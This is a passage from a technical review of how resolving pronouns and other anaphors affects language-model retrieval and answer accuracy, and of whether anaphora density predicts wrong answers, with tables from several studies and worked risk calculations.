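Two studies rewrote the text given to a model and then measured its answers. In *From Ambiguity to Accuracy* (2025), Jang, Hong and colleagues had GPT-4o mini replace pronouns and abbreviations in short passages with what they stood for. One passage explains that a thrown basketball moves in a parabola "as it is in a uniform gravitational field", and the rewrite replaces "it" with "the basketball". When asked which path in space-time looks like a curved line in space, Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters wrongly chose the basketball after reading the original, but gave the correct answer, a ballistic trajectory, after reading the rewrite.

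The rewriting barely affected search. Across eight search models, the average score for ranking the right passage near the top rose by 0 to 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. That may be because most of the passages were complete paragraphs that named their subject somewhere. GPT-4o mini also rewrote each passage separately, so it could not restore an antecedent from outside the passage. The experiment therefore tested only references that a reader could resolve from the passage itself.

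Answers improved more. The table shows scores before and after rewriting on Belebele, a multiple-choice reading test, and SQuAD 2.0, where the model must produce the answer from a Wikipedia paragraph.

| Model | Belebele (% correct) | SQuAD 2.0 (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 81 → 84 | 64 → 69 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 88 → 91 | 56 → 78 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 78 → 86 | 30 → 55 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 86 → 90 | 40 → 80 |
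| Gemma 2 2B | 26 → 31 | 52 → 62 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 54 → 55 | 76 → 84 |
| Mistral 7B | 85 → 85 | 41 → 44 |

No model gained more than 0.3 points on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. Jang and colleagues conclude that smaller models benefit more, but their SQuAD results do not consistently support this. The larger Llama model gained 22 points and the smaller one 5, and the larger Qwen model also gained more than the smaller one.

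The SQuAD gains are large enough to call for caution. It would be surprising if unresolved pronouns had halved Qwen2.5 7B's score on SQuAD but had no effect on BoolQ. SQuAD 2.0 contains questions that the paragraph does not answer, and a score of 40 suggests that the model had problems besides resolving references, such as giving answers in the expected form. GPT-4o mini is also stronger than most of the models that read its rewrites, so part of the gain may come from other improvements it made to the text.

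The other study avoids this last problem by using a dedicated coreference system. Liu, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Context Gaps*, processed long documents in four steps:

1. Maverick, the system that beat Llama on pronouns from ordinary text, resolved references in overlapping windows of up to 512 tokens.
2. A program gave each pair of mentions a score, which is the share of the windows containing both in which Maverick linked them. For mentions that never shared a window, it multiplied the scores along a chain of mentions between them.
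3. Mentions with a score above 0.9 went into the same cluster. The program chose the most frequent mention that was not a pronoun to represent the cluster.
4. It replaced the other mentions with that one and gave the new text to a language model, along with the question.

In the running example, "the contract" would represent the cluster that includes "it", and the second sentence would become "The firm had sent the contract in March."

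Liu and colleagues tested five models on nine tasks. HotpotQA contains questions that require facts from several articles, and SFiction contains questions about science fiction stories. The average in the table combines different kinds of scores, so it is useful only for comparing the two versions of the text.

| Model | Average of nine tasks | HotpotQA | SFiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 64.6 → 67.8 | 68.3 → 75.9 | 88.9 → 88.2 |
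| GPT-4o | 60.2 → 63.8 | 64.1 → 71.7 | 80.6 → 81.9 |
| GPT-4o mini | 57.8 → 61.2 | 62.6 → 70.3 | 80.3 → 79.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 38.0 → 39.4 | 44.6 → 46.2 | 60.9 → 58.9 |
| Qwen2 7B | 37.2 → 38.4 | 46.2 → 47.1 | 62.3 → 61.0 |

Rewriting raised HotpotQA scores by about 8 points for each of the three OpenAI models, which makes sense because the model has to recognise the same person or place in several articles. Asking GPT-4o to reason step by step about the original text raised its score by only 3 points. On a set of questions about online courses, rewriting helped GPT-4o most, by 6 points, when the answer was near the middle of the document, where Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that models are worst at tracking position.

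Four of the five models did slightly worse on SFiction when names replaced pronouns. This is harder to explain, since stories rely heavily on pronouns and ought to benefit. The differences are small and may be due to chance, but coreference systems also make their most consequential mistakes on long chains of pronouns, as the tests on novels showed, and each such mistake puts a wrong name into the rewritten story.

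### Do the gains last?

The models in both studies date from 2024. Later models are better at resolving references that they can see, so they may gain less from text that already resolves them. The two studies disagree about whether stronger models gain less. In Liu and colleagues' study, the stronger models gained more than twice as much as the two small ones, so the benefit might persist as models improve. Neither study shows whether a model from late 2026 would gain 8 points on HotpotQA or none.

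The evidence for missing antecedents is better. Huang and colleagues gave four models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2, the latest message of a real conversation with different amounts of the preceding history, and used GPT-5 to compare the answers. Without any history, quality dropped substantially for every model, as expected, since a model can't tell what "the second one" means without the list.

Models did not need the full conversation history. The latest exchange alone often worked as well, and one-sentence summaries of the assistant's earlier answers often worked better. In one case, a user asked for code that used a method called UMAP and later said to use t-SNE "instead". The model needed the history only to learn what "instead" replaced. A model that could see its earlier code copied a setting that did not belong in the new version, while a model without that code got it right.

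People also still rewrite questions better than automatic systems do. In *Faithful Query Resolution for Conversational Search*, Zerhoudi, Kostric and Mitrović (2026) compared their rewriters with questions that people had resolved by hand, on the same search engine. The hand-resolved questions scored 0.345 for ranking, and the best automatic version scored 0.231. The gap reflects everything that people put into a rewrite, not only the resolved pronouns.

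### The cost of a wrong substitution

Replacing an ambiguous pronoun with a name hides the ambiguity. If a program has to replace "she" in the running example, it will produce either "before Marta left for Lisbon" or "before Ines left for Lisbon". Whichever it chooses, the new text contains no sign that the sentence could mean either woman. A model that reads it will answer with a name, and a check that compares the answer with the rewritten text will accept it. With the original text, the model could at least have pointed out the ambiguity.

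The early rewriters also made errors of this kind in questions. In CANARD, a user asks whether the footballer Gabriel Batistuta lived in any other countries, meaning besides Argentina. The trained system's rewrite was about whether he lived anywhere else "besides touring in the Copa America", a tournament mentioned earlier. Another question about how many games the Cardinals won while Ozzie Smith played became one about how many games Smith won. A search engine can return good passages for either rewrite, but they would be evidence for the wrong question.

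Replacement can also delete information. Liu and colleagues' method replaces descriptions as well as pronouns. In the passage about the bank's finance chief, "the 38-year-old" would become "Victoria Chen", and the text would no longer give her age. If the system merges two contracts, the rewritten text no longer shows that there were two.

The results therefore depend heavily on the quality of the resolver. When Liu and colleagues resolved the references with a language model instead of Maverick, the answers were clearly worse. Jang and colleagues got good results with GPT-4o mini as the resolver, but on short passages, where there are fewer chances to treat two people as one or lose track of someone.

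A rewriter can resolve a reference correctly and still add something the user did not ask. Zerhoudi and colleagues describe a user who corrects a misunderstanding by saying "I mean black garlic," which a rewriter turned into a question about how to use black garlic in gourmet cooking. They wrote a more cautious version that resolves pronouns and other references to earlier turns but otherwise keeps the user's words. On a set of older conversations, it ranked passages better than their other automatic rewriters, scoring 0.231 against 0.153 to 0.221. But it found only 45% of the relevant passages, while a rewriter that added more context found 58%.

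They compromised by searching with the cautious rewrite, a freer rewrite and the original message, giving the cautious one double weight when combining the results. This recovered some of the missing passages (52%) with almost no loss in ranking quality. In live tests against simulated users, it also found better passages than their four other systems. However, the system with the worst passage ranking of the five had the highest user satisfaction, 3.77 out of 5 against 3.61 for the combined search, though language models gave these ratings and the difference is small.

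Keeping the original text beside the rewrite is a sensible precaution for documents too, because a model given both "she" and a proposed name can still resolve the pronoun differently. A resolver could also follow Baldwin's approach and leave ambiguous pronouns such as "she" alone. Liu and colleagues tested neither option. Their program keeps a pronoun only when its cluster contains no better replacement.

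Rewriting also takes time because it runs an additional model before each search, as *Learning Contextual Retrieval for Robust Conversational Search* (2025) points out in arguing for a search model that reads the conversation directly. About a third of real messages already stand alone, so a system could save time by first checking whether the query needs rewriting. *QueryBandits for Hallucination Mitigation* (2025) uses features of the query to guide the rewriting.

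## Query statistics: does anaphora density predict wrong answers?

If a system could predict from a question alone that its answer was likely to be wrong, it could ask the user for more detail, search for more text or pass the question to a stronger model. A query property that helps predict wrong answers before the model responds is called a *risk signal*. Anaphora density, the number of anaphors divided by the number of words, is a good candidate because a program can estimate it almost instantly without running the model.

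No published study appears to have tested whether anaphora density predicts wrong answers. The closest evidence comes from Watson and colleagues, who found that questions containing an anaphor are slightly more likely to get a wrong answer.

### How the questions got their risk labels

Watson and colleagues took 369,837 questions from 13 question-answering datasets, in three formats. Extractive questions come with a passage that contains the answer, multiple-choice questions come with a list of options, and abstractive questions come with neither. Each question then went through four steps:

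1. A language model paraphrased the question, and a program kept the first six paraphrases that were close enough in meaning to the original.
2. GPT-4o answered each paraphrase.
3. A program scored each answer against the dataset's reference answer.
4. The question became *safe* if none of the six answers was wrong, *borderline* if one to three were wrong, and *risky* if four or more were.

The paraphrases were a precaution against memorised answers, since GPT-4o had probably seen many of the original questions in training.

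The score in the third step was

> 0.6 × (judge's verdict) + 0.3 × (similarity of the text) + 0.1 × (overlap of words)

The judge was a language model that gave 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the other two measures ran from 0 to 1. An answer that the judge accepted scored at least 0.6, and one that it rejected scored at most 0.4, so with the cut-off at 0.5 the judge alone decided every case. Because the judge compared answers with a reference, a reply that asked which person the user meant would probably have counted as wrong, even if it was the most sensible one.

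Labels are available for 368,620 questions:

| Format | Questions | Safe | Borderline | Risky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extractive | 85,225 | 69% | 23% | 8% |
| Multiple choice | 82,644 | 47% | 30% | 23% |
| Abstractive | 200,751 | 33% | 22% | 45% |
| All | 368,620 | 45% | 24% | 31% |

### What the anaphora detector marks

GPT-4o also labeled each question yes or no for 17 features, including anaphora, negation and named entities. The prompt describes anaphora as a word such as "he", "this" or "that one" whose antecedent is not in the question, so a reader could not resolve it from the question alone. One example in the prompt is "Is he the same person who founded the company?" GPT-4o flagged 80,787 questions, or 22%, for anaphora.

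The flag therefore tests for a missing antecedent more than it counts anaphors. The detector should not flag a question that names Marta and then calls her "she," but it did not always follow its instructions. For example, it flagged a question about the guitarist of "the English Rock band" that a named musician had performed with, although the rest of the question identifies the band.

The detector's output is yes or no, so a question with one unresolved "it" counts the same as a question with four. The detector was also given only the question. For an extractive question, it could flag "he" even when the accompanying passage names the man, so GPT-4o could easily resolve some of the flagged references. The study has no data on the distance between references and their antecedents.

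### Odds ratios

To estimate the effect of each feature, Watson and colleagues used an ordinal regression, a method for labels that have an order but no exact spacing. Written in terms of risk, the model is

> log( P(label worse than k) / P(label k or better) ) = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … − τ_k

Here *k* is "safe" or "borderline", each *x* is 1 if the question has that feature and 0 otherwise, and the cut-offs τ come from the data. The *odds ratio*, exp(β), is the factor by which a feature multiplies the odds of a worse label when the other features stay the same. For anaphora, β is 0.214 and the odds ratio is 1.24.

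| Feature | Odds ratio |
|---|---|
| Lack of specificity ("Tell me about Tesla.") | 2.38 |
| Several subordinate clauses | 1.76 |
| Negation | 1.36 |
| Excessive details | 1.28 |
| Anaphora | 1.24 |
| Words with several meanings | 1.10 |
| Named entities | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Answerability (a verifiable answer exists) | 0.33 |

If 30% of a group of questions are risky, the odds are 0.43. Multiplying the odds by 1.24 gives 0.53, which corresponds to a risk of 35%, and multiplying them by 2.38 gives 1.02, a risk of about 50%. The result for anaphora is highly statistically significant, but with more than 360,000 questions even a very small effect would be.

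The odds ratio of 1.24 may understate the harm of a missing antecedent. The detector for lack of specificity looks for missing details such as a time, place or entity, so "Is he the same person who founded the company?" could easily be flagged for both anaphora and lack of specificity. Because the regression estimates each feature's effect while controlling for the others, some of the harm from "he" may be attributed to lack of specificity.

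These odds ratios don't account for which dataset a question came from, so Watson and colleagues also estimated how much each feature raised the share of risky questions after adjusting for dataset, format and the other features. For anaphora, they first estimated the probability π that a question would contain an anaphor, given those other variables. They then weighted each question flagged as containing an anaphor by 1/π and each unflagged question by 1/(1 − π). A flagged question with a 10% chance of containing an anaphor counts as ten questions, while one with a 50% chance counts as two. This weighting gives the flagged and unflagged groups a similar mixture of questions.

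With this method, an anaphor raised the share of risky questions by 5.9 percentage points. A second method, which sorted the questions into ten groups by π and compared flagged and unflagged questions within each group, gave an increase of 7.1 points. Lack of specificity raised the share by 20 to 21 points, and named entities made no difference.

As Watson and colleagues stress, the estimates are observational, since nobody added or removed the anaphors while keeping everything else the same. They cover only questions in English and answers from GPT-4o, which is an old model by late 2026. A newer model would probably get more of the questions right, and the effect of an anaphor might be larger or smaller.

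### Screening questions with the flag

A gap of 5.9 points can be turned into an estimate of how well the flag would work as a filter. Let *u* be the share of unflagged questions that are risky. Of all the questions, 21.9% were flagged and 31.3% were risky, so

> 0.219 × (u + 0.059) + 0.781 × u = 0.313

This gives *u* = 0.30, so about 30% of unflagged questions and 36% of flagged ones are risky. The flag would identify about 29,000 of the 115,266 risky questions, or 25%, but would also mark about 52,000 questions that are not risky.

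Catching a quarter of the risky questions is only slightly better than chance, because flagging 22% of questions at random would catch about 22% of the risky ones. The table repeats the calculation for other features, using the gaps from the weighting method.

| Flag | Questions flagged | Risky if flagged | Risky if not flagged | Risky questions caught | Caught by flagging as many at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
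| Anaphora | 22% | 36% | 30% | 25% | 22% |
| Lack of specificity | 18% | 49% | 27% | 28% | 18% |
| Several subordinate clauses | 16% | 40% | 30% | 21% | 16% |
| Named entities | 71% | 31% | 31% | 71% | 71% |

All these figures use the adjusted gap. A real filter would meet questions as they come, so the raw gap would be more appropriate, but Watson and colleagues do not report it. They do report a raw correlation of 0.107 between the anaphora flag and the observed risk. If the correlation with the risky label is about the same, the raw gap is

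> 0.107 × √(0.313 × 0.687) / √(0.219 × 0.781) ≈ 0.12

or about 12 points. In that case 41% of flagged and 29% of unflagged questions would be risky, and the flag would catch about 28% of the risky ones. This is better than the adjusted estimate, but still only a little better than chance.

A signal is useful only if it changes what a system does. Suppose a system sends a question to a slower, more reliable model whenever the chance that the question is risky exceeds some limit. With the adjusted figures, the anaphora flag changes that decision only if the limit is between 30% and 36%. The system would send every question at a limit of 20% and none at 50%.

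Question format is a much stronger signal than the flag. Abstractive questions make up 54% of all questions but 78% of the risky ones. This signal is always available without extra analysis, because the system controls whether the model is given a passage to work from.

### From presence to density

Density adds information that a yes-or-no flag leaves out, but it also introduces two problems. It counts easy anaphors together with hard ones, and it divides by length, which has its own relationship with risk. Two invented queries show the first problem:

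| Query | Words | Anaphors | Density | Anaphors without an antecedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which countries in South America did he visit during the summer of 1986? | 13 | 1 | 0.08 | 1 |
| When Marie Curie won her second Nobel Prize, was she already a widow? | 13 | 2 | 0.15 | 0 |

The second query has twice the density, but a model can answer it from general knowledge (the answer is that she was). Nobody can answer the first without knowing who "he" is. Any density threshold low enough to flag the first query would also flag the second, and a slightly higher one would flag only the second, which causes no trouble.

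Query length distorts anaphora density even when the anaphor stays the same. "Is it still valid?" has a density of 0.25, while "Please could you tell me whether it is still valid?" has a density of 0.10, although both ask the same thing and leave out the antecedent of "it". Among queries with exactly one anaphor, density is 1 divided by the number of words, so shorter queries always rank as riskier.

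The data do not support such a simple rule. The share of risky questions rose with length among abstractive questions, while it stayed low and roughly flat among extractive ones. In the regression on all questions together, longer ones were slightly safer, possibly because the measure of length includes any accompanying passage, and questions with passages are the safest. Watson and colleagues found that vague wording raised the risk most in short, open-ended questions, so length still matters. A program could treat the anaphor and the length as separate inputs and learn how they interact. Density, which divides one by the other, fixes the interaction in advance, possibly in the wrong form.

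Measuring pronoun density is an idea that comes partly from readability research. Coh-Metrix, a program that Arthur Graesser, Danielle McNamara and colleagues introduced in 2004, measures how well the parts of a text hold together. Its measures include the number of pronouns per 1,000 words and the ratio of pronouns to noun phrases, because a text full of pronouns is difficult if the reader cannot tell what they refer to. But stories contain many pronouns and are often easier to read than textbooks, so a high count can also indicate an easy text.

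Coh-Metrix was also designed for longer texts. One extra pronoun changes the density by about 0.003 in a 300-word passage but by 0.25 in a four-word query. A count of all pronouns would include "you" and "me" too, which need no antecedent in the text. By that count, the polite version of "Is it still valid?" has three pronouns in ten words, a density of 0.30, compared with 0.25 for the short version.

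Counting only *unresolved* anaphors would avoid most of these problems. A coreference system could process the query, together with the conversation and any documents the model will see, and count the pronouns left without an antecedent. The count would be 1 for the query about South America and 0 for the one about Marie Curie, and adding a polite opening would not change either count. If an earlier message named the traveller, the count for the South America query would also fall to 0, but its anaphora density would stay at 0.08.

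This count would wrongly include the "it" in "Is it raining in Lisbon?", which needs no antecedent. It would also miss ambiguous pronouns such as the "she" in the sentence about Marta and Ines, because most coreference systems would link the pronoun to one of the two women and treat it as resolved. To catch these, the program would have to compare the scores of the top two candidates. The anaphora flag in the study by Watson and colleagues is roughly a yes-or-no version of this count, restricted to the question itself, and it was a weak signal. Checking the conversation and documents might make the signal stronger by removing references that the model can resolve, but this is untested.

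### Signals that use the whole question

A classifier can use the full text of a question instead of a single feature. Watson, Cho and Srishankar (2025), in *Is There No Such Thing as a Bad Question?*, trained one called HalluciBot on questions from the same 13 datasets. GPT-3.5 answered each question and five rewordings of it, and HalluciBot learned to predict whether at least one of the six answers would be wrong. HalluciBot is a small network that, once trained, runs without a large language model.

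On test questions, HalluciBot's accuracy was 69.5%. It caught 82.6% of the questions with at least one wrong answer, and 70.3% of the questions it flagged had one. These figures can't be fairly compared with the anaphora flag's far lower ones, because HalluciBot's target was much more common. At least one answer was wrong for 59% of the test questions, so flagging every question would give an F1 of 74, compared with HalluciBot's 76. The figures also imply that HalluciBot flagged about half of the questions that GPT-3.5 answered correctly every time.

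Much of what HalluciBot learned may be about question format. When Watson, Cho and Srishankar began each question with a tag marking it as extractive, multiple choice or abstractive, validation accuracy rose from 64% to 73%. The gain on the test set was smaller, perhaps because 94% of the test questions were multiple choice.

Other researchers predict errors from the internal states of the model that will answer the question. Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Internal States Reveal Hallucination Risk Faced With a Query*, trained a small network to predict whether Llama 2 7B's answer would be good or bad. Its input was the vector that Llama computes for the last token of a query, before it writes anything. The network's accuracy averaged 84% over 15 kinds of task, ranging from 77% for translation to 96% for converting numbers. The prediction took 0.05 seconds, while writing an answer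 of up to 50 tokens took 3.4 seconds. Asking Llama whether it could answer accurately was of little use because it almost always answered yes.

These accuracies are probably higher than they would be in ordinary use. Ji and colleagues assigned a label only when three automatic measures of quality agreed, which would leave out many borderline answers. The network also transferred poorly to other tasks. When trained on question answering, it was right 73% of the time on unseen question-answering datasets and 65% on translation. When trained on translation, it was right 38% of the time on question answering, which is worse than guessing.

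They also predicted Llama's errors from the internal states of a different model, Mistral 7B. On question answering, prediction accuracy fell only from 82.6% to 81.0%. Much of the signal therefore seems to come from the question, or from gaps in knowledge that the two models share. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to detect risky questions for a closed model, whose internal states are unavailable.

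Later work has refined the method. A model may answer the same question correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next, so a label based on a single answer depends partly on chance. *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing* (2026) describes training probes on the share of the model's answers that are wrong, which worked better than right-or-wrong labels on open-ended questions. Probes that learned which tokens to focus on also did better than probes that averaged over all of them, which could matter when a question's only flaw is one "it". For models that also take images, *HALP* (2026) reports an AUC of about 0.93 in the best cases, again using the question's last token before the model produces any output.

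*Neural Uncertainty Principle* (2026) reports that two simpler internal measures predicted wrong answers poorly. The model's uncertainty over the words of the prompt was close to useless, and lower surprise at those words often went with worse answers. Unclear references may be one reason. "Is it still valid?" is an ordinary question that would not surprise a model, but it is impossible to answer without context.

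### Signals that need an answer

If a system can afford to produce an answer before judging the risk, it has more to work with. One option is to ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. Watson, Cho and Srishankar compared two ways of doing this with GPT-3.5, over all three formats:

| | Same question six times | Question and five rewordings |
|---|---|---|
| All six answers right | 56% | 44% |
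| At least one answer right | 78% | 79% |
| Agreement among answers (Fleiss's kappa) | 0.82 | 0.69 |

Fleiss's kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, and its maximum is 1. Rewording exposed answers that depended on the exact phrasing, which repetition alone would have missed.

Agreement between a model's repeated answers does not show that they are right. When GPT-3.5 answered abstractive questions repeatedly, agreement (kappa) was 0.80 and 56% of the answers were right. On multiple-choice questions, kappa was 0.76, but 74% were right. The model repeated many of its wrong answers to the abstractive questions.

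Ambiguous pronouns are likely to cause this kind of consistent error. If a model always takes "she" to refer to the subject of the sentence, it will say every time that Marta went to Lisbon. In the AmbiCoref tests, GPT-4o was almost as consistent on ambiguous sentences as on clear ones, so comparing repeated answers would hardly have separated the two.

The probabilities behind an answer have a similar weakness, because a model can assign a high probability to an unsupported statement. *HaluNet* (2025) therefore combines three measurements from a single answer: how likely the model considered each word it wrote, how widely it spread its probability over other words, and its internal vectors. None of the three would necessarily reveal that a fluent, confident sentence is about the wrong person.

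### Choosing a rewrite from the features

The 17 features could also help a system choose how to improve a question. *No One Size Fits All* (Cho, Watson and colleagues, 2026), an updated version of *QueryBandits for Hallucination Mitigation*, tested this with a *bandit*, a program that repeatedly chooses between options and gradually learns which one earns the highest reward. A *contextual* bandit also receives information about each case, here the question's features.

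The options were to paraphrase the question, simplify it, disambiguate it, expand it with more detail, or define its difficult terms. GPT-4o rewrote and answered the question, and the reward came from the same weighted score as in the study of risky questions. The tests covered 13 datasets, with about 1,050 questions for each combination of dataset and format.

| Strategy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
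| No rewrite | 68.1% |
| Always paraphrase | 68.2% |
| Always disambiguate | 66.1% |
| Always expand | 61.9% |
| Thompson sampling (a bandit method) without the features | 72.2% |
| EXP3 (another bandit method) without the features | 75.6% |
| Thompson sampling with the features | 76.6% |

Cho and colleagues emphasise that the features added 4.4 points to Thompson sampling. But the best method without features was only 1 point behind the best method with them, so most of the 8.5-point gain over no rewriting did not depend on information about the question's language.

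They also report that their best bandit beat the original wording on 87.5% of questions. But GPT-4o already answered 68% of them correctly without a rewrite, so most of these wins must be right answers that earned slightly more reward because their text came closer to the reference.

Always disambiguating did worse than leaving the question alone, even though this rewrite should help most with anaphora. It replaces unclear pronouns and time expressions with explicit references, but the rewriter receives only the question. If the antecedent is missing, the rewriter can only insert a placeholder, as instructed, and GPT-4o has to answer a question about an unnamed entity. In earlier experiments, the gains from replacing pronouns came mostly from rewriters that had the surrounding text.

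The bandit did not learn to use this rewrite for anaphora either. The feature that most favoured disambiguation was the presence of several subordinate clauses. Questions with an anaphor scored about 5 to 7 points lower than questions without one, whichever rewrite the bandit chose, while vague questions scored 15 to 18 points lower. The anaphora gap is close to the 5.9 to 7.1 points in the study by Watson and colleagues, but this is weak confirmation because much the same team used the same detector, datasets and model family in both studies.

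Cho and colleagues also used an unusual selection of questions, keeping one only if GPT-4o got the original wording right and between one and three of five rewordings wrong. When they used the original benchmark wording and allowed the bandit to leave it unchanged, the bandit soon learned to leave it alone almost every time. Rewriting therefore helped with questions that GPT-4o could answer but sometimes got wrong when they were reworded, and the gains may not carry over to other questions.

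### A cheap signal among others

The anaphora flag is too weak to use alone, but a weak signal can still improve a combined estimate if it carries information that the others lack. In the regression by Watson and colleagues, the odds ratios of separate features multiply. Suppose that 25% of questions with neither feature are risky, which means odds of 0.33:

| Features present | Odds | Risky |
|---|---|---|
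| Neither | 0.33 | 25% |
| Anaphora only | 0.33 × 1.24 = 0.41 | 29% |
| Lack of specificity only | 0.33 × 2.38 = 0.79 | 44% |
| Both | 0.33 × 1.24 × 2.38 = 0.98 | 50% |

The anaphora flag changes the estimate for a clear question by 4 points and for a vague one by 5 or 6. The calculation assumes that the features do not interact, and neither Watson and colleagues nor Cho and colleagues modelled interactions. An unresolved "it" may do either less or more harm in a question that is already vague than in a clear one.

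Flagging questions by searching for a list of pronouns takes almost no compute, but it cannot distinguish "she" in the question about Marie Curie from "he" in the one about South America. The detector that Cho and colleagues used can, and it gave the same 17 labels almost every time they repeated it, though the labels could still be wrong. It wrote about 110 tokens per question, compared with 70 for the median answer. The whole process, including the rewrite, the answer and the check, cost only about $0.00035 per question, but the extra steps add delay. A system could reduce the delay by searching for pronouns first and running the detector only on questions that contain one.

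If a system can access the model's internal states, a probe trained on them may already capture the information the flag would add. Researchers could check this by training the same probe with and without the flag and comparing the two on each format separately, since format accounts for so much of the risk. They would also need to test on real conversations, where most messages depend on earlier ones, because most benchmark questions are meant to stand alone.

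Even if the flag didn't improve the prediction, it could still help a system decide how to respond. A high probe score indicates that the answer may be wrong, but not why. If the system also knows that "he" has no antecedent, it can look for a name in the conversation and, if it finds none, ask the user who "he" is.
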